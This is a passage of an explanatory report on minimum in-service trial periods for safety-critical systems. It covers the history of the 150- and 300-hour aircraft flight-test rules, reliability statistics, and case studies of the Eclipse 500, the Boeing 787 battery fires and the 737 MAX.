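# Minimum in-service trial periods before deploying new safety-critical systems

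## What is a minimum in-service trial, and what is it for?

Before a new type of aircraft can be certified in the United States, its maker must fly it for at least 150 hours under conditions close to ordinary service. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type that no certified aircraft has used before. The rule is in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets the same minimums in *21.A.35 Flight Tests*. Gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes are exempt. Most other new types must fly the full hours, however well they did in earlier tests.

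An in-service trial is a period in which a new system does real or closely simulated work on a limited scale, under observation, before general use. A minimum trial must last at least a set number of hours or days, or cover a set distance, regardless of early results. Such rules exist for systems whose failure can kill people, because some faults appear only after a machine has done its ordinary job for a while.

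For aircraft, the CAA's *GM 21.A.35(b)(2) Objective and Content of Function and Reliability Testing* gives a fair idea of what counts as "closely simulated" work. The test aircraft should be very close to the final design and fly a continuous schedule, as though already in service. A substantial share of the hours should be flown on a single aircraft. The programme should cover a range of airfields and outside conditions, both routine and training flights, and some simulated abnormal conditions. Where possible, an operator should help define the programme, presumably because operators know what normal service involves.

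### Tests, trials and waiting periods

The US rule distinguishes a trial from a test against a specification. Some of the flights it requires establish whether the aircraft complies with written requirements. Such a test requires somebody to have thought of the hazard in advance, turned it into a requirement and devised a way to measure it. The 150 or 300 hours are meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and function properly. They can reveal a fault nobody foresaw, such as a pump that overheats on the third short flight of a hot afternoon, even if no requirement covers those conditions.

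The trial is in addition to the specification tests. An applicant must show that the structure complies, and must finish the ground tests, before any of these flights begin.

A waiting period, unlike an in-service trial, is a fixed time during which people may test a finished system but may not put it to a given use. For example, a government might order a company to hold back a finished AI model for ninety days while outside experts examined it. The model might do no real work during that time, and the evidence gathered would depend on what the experts chose to try. In a ninety-day in-service trial, the system does real work throughout, so evidence accumulates even about things that nobody thought to check.

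A rule can combine an in-service trial with a waiting period. The eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires at least 100 hours of "proving tests" for an aeroplane type new to airline service, in addition to its certification tests. During those hours the airline may carry mail and other cargo with approval, but no passengers except people needed for the test or designated by the regulator. This is a trial for cargo, but it works like a waiting period for passengers, measured in hours flown rather than days.

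### Three purposes, and why they pull apart

The first purpose of a trial is to find design faults that appear early. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), extended its 150-hour trial to light turbine aircraft in *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), which explains that the flying is meant to uncover flaws that would otherwise show very early in an aeroplane's life. A failure during such a trial is therefore a useful result. If the flights reveal a problem that would make further flying unduly hazardous or further data meaningless, the applicant must stop until it has shown a correction, after which the flying resumes.

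A trial can also be used to estimate a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the total use across all units of a system, measured in hours, distance, flights or requests. Ten aircraft that fly 15 hours each have the same exposure as one that flies 150 hours. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, the two primary purposes of reliability testing are to estimate failure rates and to learn how products fail so that they can be improved.

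Finding faults and estimating the failure rate can interfere with each other, though. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood (2000), a specialist in software reliability, explains that repairing a program may introduce a new fault, and that nothing in the record before the repair limits how bad that fault could be. According to Littlewood, the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. A trial that finds and fixes nine faults has done well at finding faults, but only the hours after the ninth fix can be used to estimate the failure rate.

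The choice of operating conditions causes a second conflict. These conditions are the mix of environments, tasks and users that a system meets, and how often each occurs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that predicting reliability in use requires test cases that are statistically representative of that use. Someone looking for faults would prefer mostly difficult cases. The CAA's programme combines routine flights with deliberately abnormal ones, which is a sensible compromise for finding faults, but its failure rate does not directly predict the rate in service.

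The third purpose is to give people time to learn and respond. Pilots and mechanics have to get used to a new machine, and a regulator has to receive reports, understand them and act. The proving tests for airlines seem to serve this purpose. They must include a representative number of flights into airports along the route, and an airline must normally fly another 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans. The regulator may also reduce the 100 hours if it finds "a satisfactory level of proficiency", which suggests that the hours are meant to give people practice rather than to measure the aeroplane.

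A trial length that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. A fault that appears about once in 1,000 flying hours has roughly an 86 per cent chance of not appearing during a 150-hour trial. Yet that rate is a million times the one failure in a billion hours that Littlewood cites as a requirement for flight-control systems. So 150 hours may be enough to remove the faults that would annoy the first customer in the first month, and still provide almost no information about the risk of disaster.

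A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying at the same time would accumulate 150 flight hours in nine minutes. On paper, this is the same exposure as a slower 150-hour trial, but mechanics would have had no time to learn anything and regulators no time to read any reports. Conversely, if one crew flew a new type occasionally for a year, the airline might learn a great deal while collecting very little data for statistical analysis.

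### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

How much a short trial can reveal depends on when failures tend to occur. According to NIST, a plot of failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub for most physical products. The rate starts high and falls quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months, then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs again at the end.

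Different causes dominate each stretch of the bathtub curve. The IEEE's explainer *Failure Rate* attributes early failures to manufacturing defects, assembly errors and flawed material. The failure rate falls as weak units fail and drop out of the population. Failures in the level stretch are random and come from external stresses and unforeseen events. Wear-out failures come from fatigue, corrosion and general deterioration. A trial of a few weeks or months therefore covers the steep early part of the curve but reveals little about wear-out.

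This curve applies only partly to the aircraft rule. Many of the early failures on it come from manufacturing defects in individual units, whereas the 150 hours of flying are meant to reveal design faults, which every unit shares. Much of that flying may be on one aircraft, which can complete its programme without problems even if the factory later produces a batch with bad welds.

Shared faults also create a danger of common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units fail together. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. A second engine protects an aircraft only to the extent that the two engines fail independently. An average failure rate can hide this problem, because a thousand failures spread over a year produce the same annual figure as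 a thousand on one afternoon.

The bathtub curve describes software poorly, because software does not corrode or wear out, and every copy of a program has the same faults. Littlewood points out that if a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. He concedes that engineers often struggle to reproduce a failure, because the trigger may include what other programs on the same computer were doing. The uncertainty is in when the triggering input will next occur, which depends on the world around the program and not on the program's age. It therefore still makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software, and Littlewood calls the usual contrast between "random" hardware failures and "systematic" software failures very misleading.

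One consequence is that engineers can't make software fail sooner by raising the stress, as they often can with hardware. In one of NIST's worked examples, heating a component from 25°C to 125°C speeds up a failure mechanism 133 times. But software failures, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. A faster computer helps only if someone can supply it with more of the inputs that matter.

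A program's failure rate falls because people fix the faults they find, not merely because the program has been running for a while. They tend to find the frequent faults first, so those that remain can be extremely rare. Littlewood reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in some 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year.

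A good record in one place also does not guarantee a good record in another, so a trial's result applies only to the operating conditions of the trial. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at the next, and he knew of no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

### How to count the length

Calendar time is the simplest measure of a trial's length, and the right one for things that continue whether or not the system is in use, such as the seasons, corrosion, or an agency's review of reports. Exposure, the amount of use the system gets, is better for most estimates of failure rate, because time spent idle in a hangar does not show how often a machine fails in use.

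Trials of some systems need to count demands rather than hours. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so hours spent on standby are poor evidence that it will work. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand. If such a system met one real demand a year, a twelve-month trial would test its response only once.

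Littlewood and Strigini observe that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so even for aircraft it may be wiser to state the requirement per flight than per hour. The choice matters for a trial because 150 hours could mean 15 ten-hour flights or 150 one-hour flights, and the second has ten times as many landings.

### A fixed minimum or a criterion

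A fixed minimum ends when the count reaches a set number, whereas a criterion ends the trial when the evidence meets a standard, however long that takes. A criterion is often more rational, but on its own it can let a design pass through luck, since any design that gets through its first hour without a failure has a perfect record at that point.

US aviation rules combine a fixed period with a performance target. When some twin-engine aeroplanes get early approval for routes far from any diversion airport, their makers must run a system for tracking and solving problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours of the world fleet. They must then continue until the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over twelve months, is at or below a set limit and the FAA judges it stable. For approvals of up to 180 minutes' flying from an airport, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A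 fleet at that limit would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, so the fixed period is long enough to produce some to count. The aeroplanes carry passengers during this time, so the rule determines how long the close monitoring lasts, not when service may begin.

A big practical advantage of requiring a fixed number of flight hours is that people can agree on whether an applicant has met it. When the FAA extended its trial requirement to light turbine aircraft, the manufacturer Cessna wanted the need for a trial to depend on the scope of the project, for instance on how many complex integrated systems the aircraft had. The FAA conceded that complexity might be an appropriate criterion, but replied that agreeing on what counts as a complex system would be difficult and burdensome, and would delay the extension. The drawback of a fixed number is that a simple, well-tried design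 may have to fly the same 150 hours as a far more complex one.

Minimum trials raise three questions. The first is whether their benefits justify their drawbacks for safety-critical systems in general, not only aircraft. The second is how the length of a trial should depend on how rare the feared failures are. The third is how much of the idea applies to AI systems, since a company can copy a finished model in minutes and go from a few users to millions without building anything.

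## Which rules already set a minimum trial, and how were the numbers chosen?

The 150- and 300-hour flight minimums for new aircraft go back to a US rule that set no number of hours. In 1947 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the country's air safety regulations, decided that new types needed "service tests" before certification. The Board's *Service Tests for Aircraft* (1947) cites a study of accidents and maintenance problems in relatively new models, which indicated that extensive maintenance difficulties were likely soon after a new type entered operation. The Board had little doubt that these difficulties led to accidents from mechanical malfunction, and it considered the situation serious until they were overcome. It expected tests aimed specifically at reliability, before certification, to make a real difference.

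The Civil Aeronautics Board had sent a similar draft to the aircraft industry in August 1946, and the rule took effect on 15 March 1947. After the ordinary certification flights, the official in charge of certification could order whatever additional flights he found necessary for "reasonable assurance" that the aeroplane and its equipment were reliable. The amount of additional flying depended on the aeroplane's complexity, the number and kind of its new features, and what earlier tests and experience had shown. A companion amendment put the same requirement into another part of the regulations, with no exemption for light aircraft.

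The Board left the length of the trial to judgement. The rule includes no figures from the accident study, which might have helped to set a number. If troubles in new aircraft had typically faded after 200 hours, for example, the Board could have argued for a trial of about that length.

### The exemption for small aircraft

The universal rule lasted less than four years. According to the FAA, the Board exempted aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds (2,722 kg) or less in December 1950. The Board expected these to be mainly personal aeroplanes and wanted simpler rules for them. It also wrote that experience "seems to indicate" that the tests burdened manufacturers out of proportion to the safety gained.

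The Board set the limit by judgement, with the small aircraft of the day in mind. These typically had a single piston engine of less than 300 horsepower and weighed under 3,000 pounds, about half the limit. Sixty years later, small jets with complex electronics fell under the same exemption, so the FAA ended it for turbine aircraft in 2011.

### How 150 hours became the standard

The number 150 appears in the Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1954), which explained how to apply the Board's rules to transport aeroplanes. The manual replaced several older documents, so the number may be older.

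The Administration set a default trial length so that similar aeroplanes would get similar trials, even though a separate board of officials supervised each new type. It wrote that "fixed arbitrary test times" would obviously be contrary to the intent of the rule, so it let the boards adjust the default.

The default was 150 hours for a conventional aeroplane with no other relevant experience. A board could add hours if early flights ran into difficulties, or if the design was radically new or extremely complex. The manual's example of extreme complexity is an aeroplane meant to fly at 40,000 feet, with features such as automatic dive-recovery flaps, retractable windscreens and automatic control of engine cooling. Such an aeroplane might need up to 300 hours.

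A board could also subtract hours for experience outside the official trial. Two hours of airline crew training, or similarly intensive flying, counted as one official hour, as did five hours of less intensive flying. An aeroplane that had already flown 200 hours of crew training could therefore get 100 hours of credit and fly only 50 official hours, provided that 50 were enough to check every component in flight. These ratios look like rules of thumb, and the manual gives no calculation for them or for the 150 hours.

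The boards also estimated the length from the bottom up. They listed the components to check, the operations to perform on each and the flight time needed, then added up the times and allowed for overlap. But they had to adjust the total in line with the guidance on hours, so the default still strongly influenced the result.

The manual is more specific about how to use the time:

- Crews should operate components repeatedly, in the sequences and combinations likely in service.
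- They should look for ways in which pilots might make mistakes or have too much to do, and practise the emergency procedures for failed components.
- Inspectors should examine the aeroplane on the ground at intervals for parts that had failed or were starting to fail.
- A government flight-test agent should take part in every flight, although the manufacturer's pilots remained in command.

If the manufacturer changed a part during the trial, the changed part needed a new check, but the boards were to avoid unduly extending the programme. They could accept a special test that subjected the old and new parts to an intensified version of the conditions that had caused the failure. This is reasonable for a broken bracket, because a stronger bracket leaves most of the aeroplane unchanged, but much less so for software, where, as Littlewood warned, a repair may introduce a new fault of unknown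 severity. Even for hardware, the special test allows some parts to finish a 150-hour trial with far fewer than 150 hours of use.

### From guidance to a legal minimum

The Administration's policies were recommendations, and other methods were acceptable if they gave equivalent safety. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1959) still lists its section on additional flight tests among these policies. The hours are now binding, and the current US wording puts "at least" before both numbers, as quoted in training material from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations.

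Both numbers have changed in meaning. In 1954 a board could go below 150 hours if an aeroplane had enough other experience, but 150 is now the minimum for any covered aircraft. The 300 hours were once an upper estimate for an extremely complex aeroplane. They are now a minimum that depends only on the engine, so even a simple aircraft needs 300 hours if its turbine engine is new, and a highly automated one with a familiar engine needs 150.

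This reversed the Board's original approach, which in 1947 made complexity the first factor in determining the length of a trial. The FAA reasonably told Cessna that people would struggle to agree on what counted as complex, but the 1954 manual shows that officials had once worked with a looser standard, with some loss of uniformity.

A different kind of aviation test also uses the number 150. The eCFR's *§ 33.49 Endurance test* requires a piston engine to run for 150 hours. For an engine without a supercharger, the first 30 hours alternate between five minutes at take-off power and five minutes at a cruising power. Six runs of 20 hours follow, most of them alternating between maximum continuous power and a set lower level. The engine's power and speed must stay within 3 per cent of their rated values. Because the regulator prescribes almost every minute, the test checks the engine against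 a specification and can't show how it copes with unplanned conditions in ordinary service. Nothing in either rule indicates that one number was taken from the other.

### What the flying must include, and which hours count

A typical US programme specifies how many times the crew will perform each task. According to the FAA, the tasks include take-offs, landings, instrument approaches, stalls and restarting an engine in flight. The programme also covers flying at night, in rain, at high altitude and in hot, cold and humid air, and starting the engines from different power sources. An hours requirement alone would not guarantee this variety, because a crew could fly 150 hours in good weather between the same two airports.

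The aircraft must be a mature version of the design that has already passed much of its certification testing. But the FAA lets some certification flights count towards the 150 hours if the aircraft already meets the conditions for starting the trial, so a manufacturer may need to add fewer than 150 hours to its existing test programme.

European guidance is similarly flexible. In a summary of the guidance, Steven Bentley (2023) of the training company Sofema reports that all flying may count towards the 150 hours if the aircraft is not significantly different from the final design. The guidance gives no figure for the share of those hours that a single aircraft should fly.

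The 300-hour figure for function and reliability flying applies to aircraft with new turbine engines, even when the manufacturer puts the engine into an existing type of aircraft. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.35(f)(1) Flying Time for Function and Reliability Testing* advises that at least 150 of those hours should be on one dedicated aircraft in its production configuration. Five other test aircraft could supply the remaining 150 hours by flying 30 hours each, as long as their engines and associated systems were close enough to the final standard.

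Splitting the hours this way makes sense. An aircraft that flies 150 hours on a continuous schedule can reveal faults that build up over time, such as dirt collecting in a valve. Five aircraft flying 30 hours each would probably miss a fault that needs 100 hours to develop, but they can show whether the design works when it is built more than once.

The UK and US rules still differ on small aircraft. The UK's CAA exempts all aeroplanes of 2,722 kg or less, the old American limit in metric units. A small jet below that weight can therefore avoid the trial in the UK, even though the FAA decided in 2011 that such jets needed it.

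### Why the FAA kept the hours in 2011

When the FAA extended the trial to small turbine aircraft, it compared costs with benefits. It assumed that failures would lengthen the trial by 10 per cent on average, so it expected a typical programme to take 165 hours and cost about $317,000, or roughly $1,900 an hour. A new engine would double both the hours and the cost.

The FAA estimated an expected saving of $1.8 million from avoiding a single fault that had appeared on the Eclipse 500 jet after it entered service. That was about six times the cost of the shorter programme and three times that of the longer one.

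Some manufacturers objected. Cessna argued that a trial was unlikely to find anything new in a simple, well-developed aeroplane with a reliable, well-developed engine. It also complained that the burden was "not commensurate with safety gained", which was much the same as the Board's reason for the 1950 exemption. The FAA replied that the critics had supplied no data. Another objection was that experienced manufacturers would not have made Eclipse's mistakes, but the FAA refused to consider a company's expertise when deciding who had to fly the hours.

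The FAA's estimate is a decent argument for having a trial, although it relies heavily on one aircraft. The FAA left the existing minimums unchanged, and its comparison does not show that 150 hours is the right length. A 100-hour trial might have found the same fault for less money, or a 400-hour trial might have found enough additional faults to justify its cost. Choosing a length this way would require knowing how many faults each additional block of hours tends to find.

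### Rules that rely on a service record

Some rules rely on service experience without setting a minimum. The eCFR has a "restricted" category for aircraft that do special jobs such as crop spraying or firefighting. A former military type can qualify if, among other things, it has a service history with the US armed forces that the FAA finds acceptable. This may be better evidence than a short trial, since armed forces may have flown a type for decades, but the applicant can't know in advance how much history is enough. The maker of a very simple aircraft with no more than four seats can certify that it has done the tests needed to show reliability, but the rule doesn't set a number of hours.

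European rail law also allows evidence from service. *Module CV*, published by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, sets out a procedure called "type validation by in-service experience". The procedure comes from a 2010 European Commission decision and applies to "interoperability constituents", components that matter for running trains across different national networks. It concerns a component's suitability for use, which the decision distinguishes from conformity. This distinction makes sense because a component might match its drawings and still perform badly in daily traffic.

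The limits on engine shutdowns for twin-engine aeroplanes on long routes also rely on a service record, and they get stricter as the permitted flying time from an airport increases. According to the eCFR, aeroplanes approved to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport may average up to 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over twelve months, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made the required corrections. The limit is 0.02 for approvals of up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for most approvals beyond that.

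Makers of these aeroplanes and engines must report on reliability every month, or every quarter once the fleet's shutdown rate has stayed within its limit for long enough. They must also investigate shutdowns caused by their designs and tell airlines how to keep the rate within the limit. These duties continue after the aeroplane enters service, unlike the 150-hour requirement.

### Which numbers come from a risk target?

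The four minimums below all come from aviation. The first two apply before an aircraft type can get its certificate. The third applies to an airline that wants to use a type not yet proven in a given kind of operation, and the fourth to twin-engine aeroplanes that get early approval for long routes.

| Rule | Unit | Minimum | What it unlocks | Stated reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New aircraft type | Flight hours | 150 | Type certificate, if all other tests succeed | None; the 1954 manual used 150 as a default for conventional aeroplanes |
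| Aircraft with a new type of turbine engine | Flight hours | 300 | Type certificate, if all other tests succeed | None; the 1954 manual used 300 as an example for extreme complexity |
| US airline proving tests | Flight hours | 100, unless the regulator reduces it | Airline use of the type in that kind of operation | None in the regulation |
| Early approval of twins for long routes | Engine-hours of the world fleet | 250,000 | End of compulsory problem tracking, once the shutdown rate is low enough and stable | None in the regulation |

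Basing a minimum trial on risk means estimating how often a harmful event might occur, then calculating how much experience would probably reveal it. ICH E1, an international guideline on medicines for long-term use, follows this reasoning and uses the frequency of adverse events to work out how many patients should take a medicine before approval.

Suppose that a medicine causes a certain harm in a fraction *p* of the people who take it, and that patients respond independently. The chance that *n* patients all escape the harm is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the harm affects 1 patient in 100, a trial needs 299 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If it affects 1 in 1,000, the trial needs about 3,000.

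The length of treatment also matters, because some harms appear only after months. Three hundred patients who take a medicine for one month provide as many patient-months as 25 who take it for a year, but none of the 300 takes it long enough to show a harm that begins in the sixth month. A sensible requirement for long-term medicines therefore sets both a number of patients and a duration. Similarly, the European guidance on aircraft calls for a total number of hours, with a large share of them on a single aircraft.

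By the same calculation, a 150-hour trial has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears at random once in 50 flying hours on average, and a 300-hour trial has the same chance of revealing one that appears once in 100 hours. Those targets would justify the aircraft numbers, and they are plausible for the early troubles that worried the Board in 1947. But the 1954 manual contains no such calculation or target. The 150 hours probably began as an experienced official's idea of a decent trial and later became law.

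The shutdown limits for twin-engine aeroplanes are different, because they get stricter as the distance from an airport grows. The regulation does not explain the values, but a rough calculation shows why they could have come from a risk target. On a ten-hour flight with engines at a limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is about 4 in 10,000. If the aeroplane then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine also shuts down is about 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 in 100 million per flight, or about 2.4 in a billion per hour flown.

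No trial of reasonable length could measure a rate that low directly, but single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count. Since a disaster requires both engines to fail, halving the rate of single shutdowns cuts the chance of losing both to a quarter. A regulator can therefore start from a tolerable risk of disaster and work back to a limit on single shutdowns that airlines can check every month.

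The 250,000 engine-hours are harder to derive. A fleet with a shutdown rate at the strictest limit would average only two or three shutdowns in that time, with about an 8 per cent chance of having none. That is enough time to identify a fleet far over the limit, but not one slightly over it. This may be why the rule also requires a stable twelve-month average before the tracking can stop.

The calculation for twin-engine aircraft also leaves out common-cause failures. Contaminated fuel, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines, could shut both down within minutes. A low rate of single-engine shutdowns might give no warning of such a failure.

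## Do fixed trials find the faults that matter?

A trial of a few hundred hours is good at finding faults that appear often in ordinary use. It will probably miss a rare fault, and it can miss a common one if the test crews never meet the conditions that cause it. The evidence comes from five well-documented cases, three of aircraft that entered service with undetected faults and two of programmes that started buying in bulk before their trials were over.

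### The Eclipse 500

The Eclipse 500 is a six-seat jet that the FAA certified on 30 September 2006. It weighed less than 6,000 pounds, so its maker, Eclipse Aviation, did not have to fly a trial. The FAA had announced in 2004 that it would require trials of future small jets, but it did not apply this requirement to the Eclipse because that project was already under way.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2008), which audits the US transport department, would have expected closer scrutiny of the jet than usual, because it had the engines and electronics of a much larger aircraft and came from a new manufacturer with a new business model.

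Eclipse volunteered to fly a 200-hour trial, half before certification and half after. According to the FAA's *Special Certification Review* (2008), the company finished the first half one day before it got its certificate, and nobody had defined what would count as a pass. A compulsory trial would have lasted at least 300 hours, because the engine was new.

Between July 2007 and May 2008 the FAA received 85 reports of difficulties in service with 28 of the jets. DayJet, an air-taxi company in Florida, flew all but one of those jets. The most common complaint, with 13 reports, was that the cockpit's airspeed readings disagreed. The probe that senses airspeed had no drain, so water collected inside it and froze during descents, and the problem cleared in the warmer air below. This never happened during certification, when crews flew mostly in clear weather and a dry climate.

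In 2010 the FAA considered whether a compulsory trial might have caught seven of the jet's problems. It thought that 150 or 300 hours in varied places and weather might have revealed five of them:

- water in the airspeed probe
- faults in the pitch and rudder trim, which hold the aircraft steady without constant pressure on the controls
- engine surges caused by a build-up of hard carbon
- brake problems
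- tyre problems

The FAA thought a trial was less likely to have revealed the other two faults, an autopilot sensitive to turbulence and a flaw in the software that interpreted the throttle position. Test crews would have recreated the right conditions only by chance.

Five out of seven is a good result, but the throttle flaw was probably the most dangerous of the seven. In June 2008 a crew landing at Chicago's Midway Airport pushed the throttles hard forward, and both engines stuck at maximum power. Nobody was hurt. The FAA issued an emergency directive that month because the throttle position could exceed its maximum range. The second engine gave no protection because the same software logic governed both.

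The faults a trial might have found were less dramatic. According to AIN's *FAA, Congress Turn a Critical Eye to the Eclipse 500* (2008), Eclipse told customers that the FAA had never before conducted such a review of an aircraft with no history of injuries or deaths. The review team concluded that the jet met the requirements in the areas it examined, and that most of the 85 reports concerned reliability rather than compliance with minimum standards. This is a decent argument for trials, because an aircraft can pass its specification tests and still break down too often.

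But a trial on a few test aircraft would probably also have missed some of the reliability problems. Many of the jets tended to roll to one side because of an accumulation of small manufacturing errors in the wing and the aileron, the control surface that rolls the aircraft. The review team found no such trim problems on the aircraft used for certification.

### Was the Eclipse estimate sound?

The FAA extended the trial to small turbine aeroplanes in 2011. It compared the $317,000 cost of a typical trial with a benefit of $1.8 million, which came entirely from finding one fault, in the Eclipse jet's airspeed probe. The FAA estimated that this fault had cost $2.5 million across the 264 Eclipse jets registered in the United States. It judged that a trial would have had a 0.7 to 0.75 chance of finding the fault, and multiplied $2.5 million by the lower figure to get the $1.8 million.

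The 0.7 probability of seeing the fault within 150 hours is hard to check because the fault depended on moisture. A crew might have flown 1,000 hours in a desert without seeing it, or found it within days in Florida. If the fault had instead appeared at random, that probability would mean it appeared about once every 125 hours, and there would have been about a 55 per cent chance of seeing it in Eclipse's first 100 voluntary hours.

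The FAA called the shortcomings of the voluntary trial "direct empirical evidence" for the benefits of trials. They are better evidence for including varied weather in trials, which another 100 hours in the same dry air would not have done.

The $2.5 million may also be too high. The FAA's (2008) directive to fix the probe covered only aircraft with serial numbers below 65. If only those 64 or so aircraft had incurred the cost, the expected benefit would have been about $420,000. That is still more than the cost of a 165-hour trial, but less than the $634,000 the FAA estimated for an aircraft with a new engine, like the Eclipse.

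On the other hand, the FAA counted only one of the five faults that a trial might have found, and it gave no value to the chance of preventing an accident. The cost estimate came from a different manufacturer's heavier jet, so it may have been too high. The trial would probably have been worth the money, but the claim that it would have paid for itself six times over is much less certain.

The estimate also assumes that finding the fault would have led to a lasting repair. The replacement probe had a drain but did not heat evenly enough, so Eclipse developed another for flying in icy conditions. The airspeed disagreements returned during the icing tests because water was freezing in a different part of the probe that had no drain. A trial that ended at the first repair would have missed this second freezing problem.

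### The Boeing 787's batteries

The Boeing 787, a long-haul airliner, had a battery fault that was far too rare for a normal trial to find. Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, shortly after the passengers had left.

Nine days later another battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The crew made an emergency landing, and four people had minor injuries from evacuating by the slides, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014). Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which the Flight Safety Foundation put at 50 aircraft.

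Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst its seal and release its contents) about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, two failures happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The prediction came from more than 14,000 industrial cells made by the same supplier, GS Yuasa, none of which had ever vented. But aircraft batteries go through changes in altitude that industrial ones don't, and the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two uses. The supplier had applied a good record from one set of operating conditions to a very different set, a mistake Littlewood warned about with software.

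The Boston aircraft had flown only 169 hours, so it might seem that a 300-hour trial would have caught the problem. However, that aircraft was one of about 50, and the others had flown tens of thousands of hours with only one more failure between them. Two failures in 52,000 hours is an average of one every 26,000 hours. If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one in a 300-hour trial is:

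1 − e<sup>−300/26,000</sup> ≈ 1.1 per cent

Two failures are too few to determine the rate precisely. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a failure occurring during the trial is 0.2 to 3.6 per cent, which is low even at the upper end. For an even chance of at least one failure, the trial would need to last about 18,000 hours, or roughly two years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

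The season may have mattered too. A third 787 battery overheated in January 2014, after Boeing had redesigned the system, so all three events happened in mid-winter. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought cold overnight stops might have contributed, since low temperatures encourage deposits of lithium metal inside a cell. If so, a summer trial would have been even less likely to find the fault.

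### A short test that could have found the battery fault

A better laboratory test could have revealed the danger without thousands of flight hours. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. Boeing concluded from this test and the industrial record that a short circuit would affect only one cell and would not start a fire.

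Unlike the battery on the aircraft, the test battery had no wire connecting its case to electrical ground. After the two failures, Japanese investigators repeated the nail test on three batteries. Overheating spread from cell to cell in both grounded batteries, but not in the one without a ground wire. The original test also took place below the battery's maximum operating temperature. When the NTSB and a testing company tested an ungrounded battery at that maximum, the overheating spread to every cell.

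Earlier battery failures had been warnings. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, after about 14 months of use. Investigators could not establish the cause, but suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and at least one other had then been overcharged. In July 2009 another battery vented during a test of the electrical system. The manufacturers changed the design after each event, mostly to prevent improper charging.

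They had seen batteries fail twice before the first delivery and still underestimated what a short circuit could do. More trial hours might have produced a third warning, but someone would have had to question the assumption that a short circuit would affect only one cell.

Nobody found the cause of the 2013 short circuits, so Boeing redesigned the battery system to limit the damage from any future failure, with more insulation between cells and a steel enclosure that vents gases outside the aircraft. This was a reasonable response to a rare fault of unknown cause, because checking whether a repair had reduced the failure rate would have taken a very long time.

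### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew passengers for 17 months before its first fatal accident, the crash of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both accidents involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in certain steep manoeuvres. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

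MCAS did not activate on routine flights with a working sensor, so thousands of hours of such flying would have revealed little about what happened when it did. A trial could have exposed the danger only if a sensor had failed during it.

The MAX fleet had made roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it in March 2019. Two sensor failures in that many flights is a rate of one in 250,000. At that rate, a 300-hour trial of, say, 120 flights lasting two and a half hours each would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a failure.

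Even a failure during the trial might not have led to a correction. The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on a flight the day before the crash. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and continued to their destination. Their report did not make the cause clear, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. During a trial, engineers would probably have examined such an event more carefully, and that scrutiny may be as valuable as the hours flown.

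Boeing could have studied the failure in a simulator by feeding the software a false sensor reading. It did test how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail unexpectedly, but US investigators reported in 2019 that those tests had not reproduced the sensor failure, which would also have set off several confusing cockpit warnings. As with the 787's ungrounded battery, the tests missed much of the danger because their conditions differed slightly from those on the real aircraft.

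### British Rail's diesel locomotives

In 1955 the British Transport Commission, which ran the country's railways, planned to replace steam locomotives with diesel and electric ones. It ordered 174 diesels of several designs from competing manufacturers, under what it called the pilot scheme. It intended to run them for up to three years and then order the best designs in quantity.

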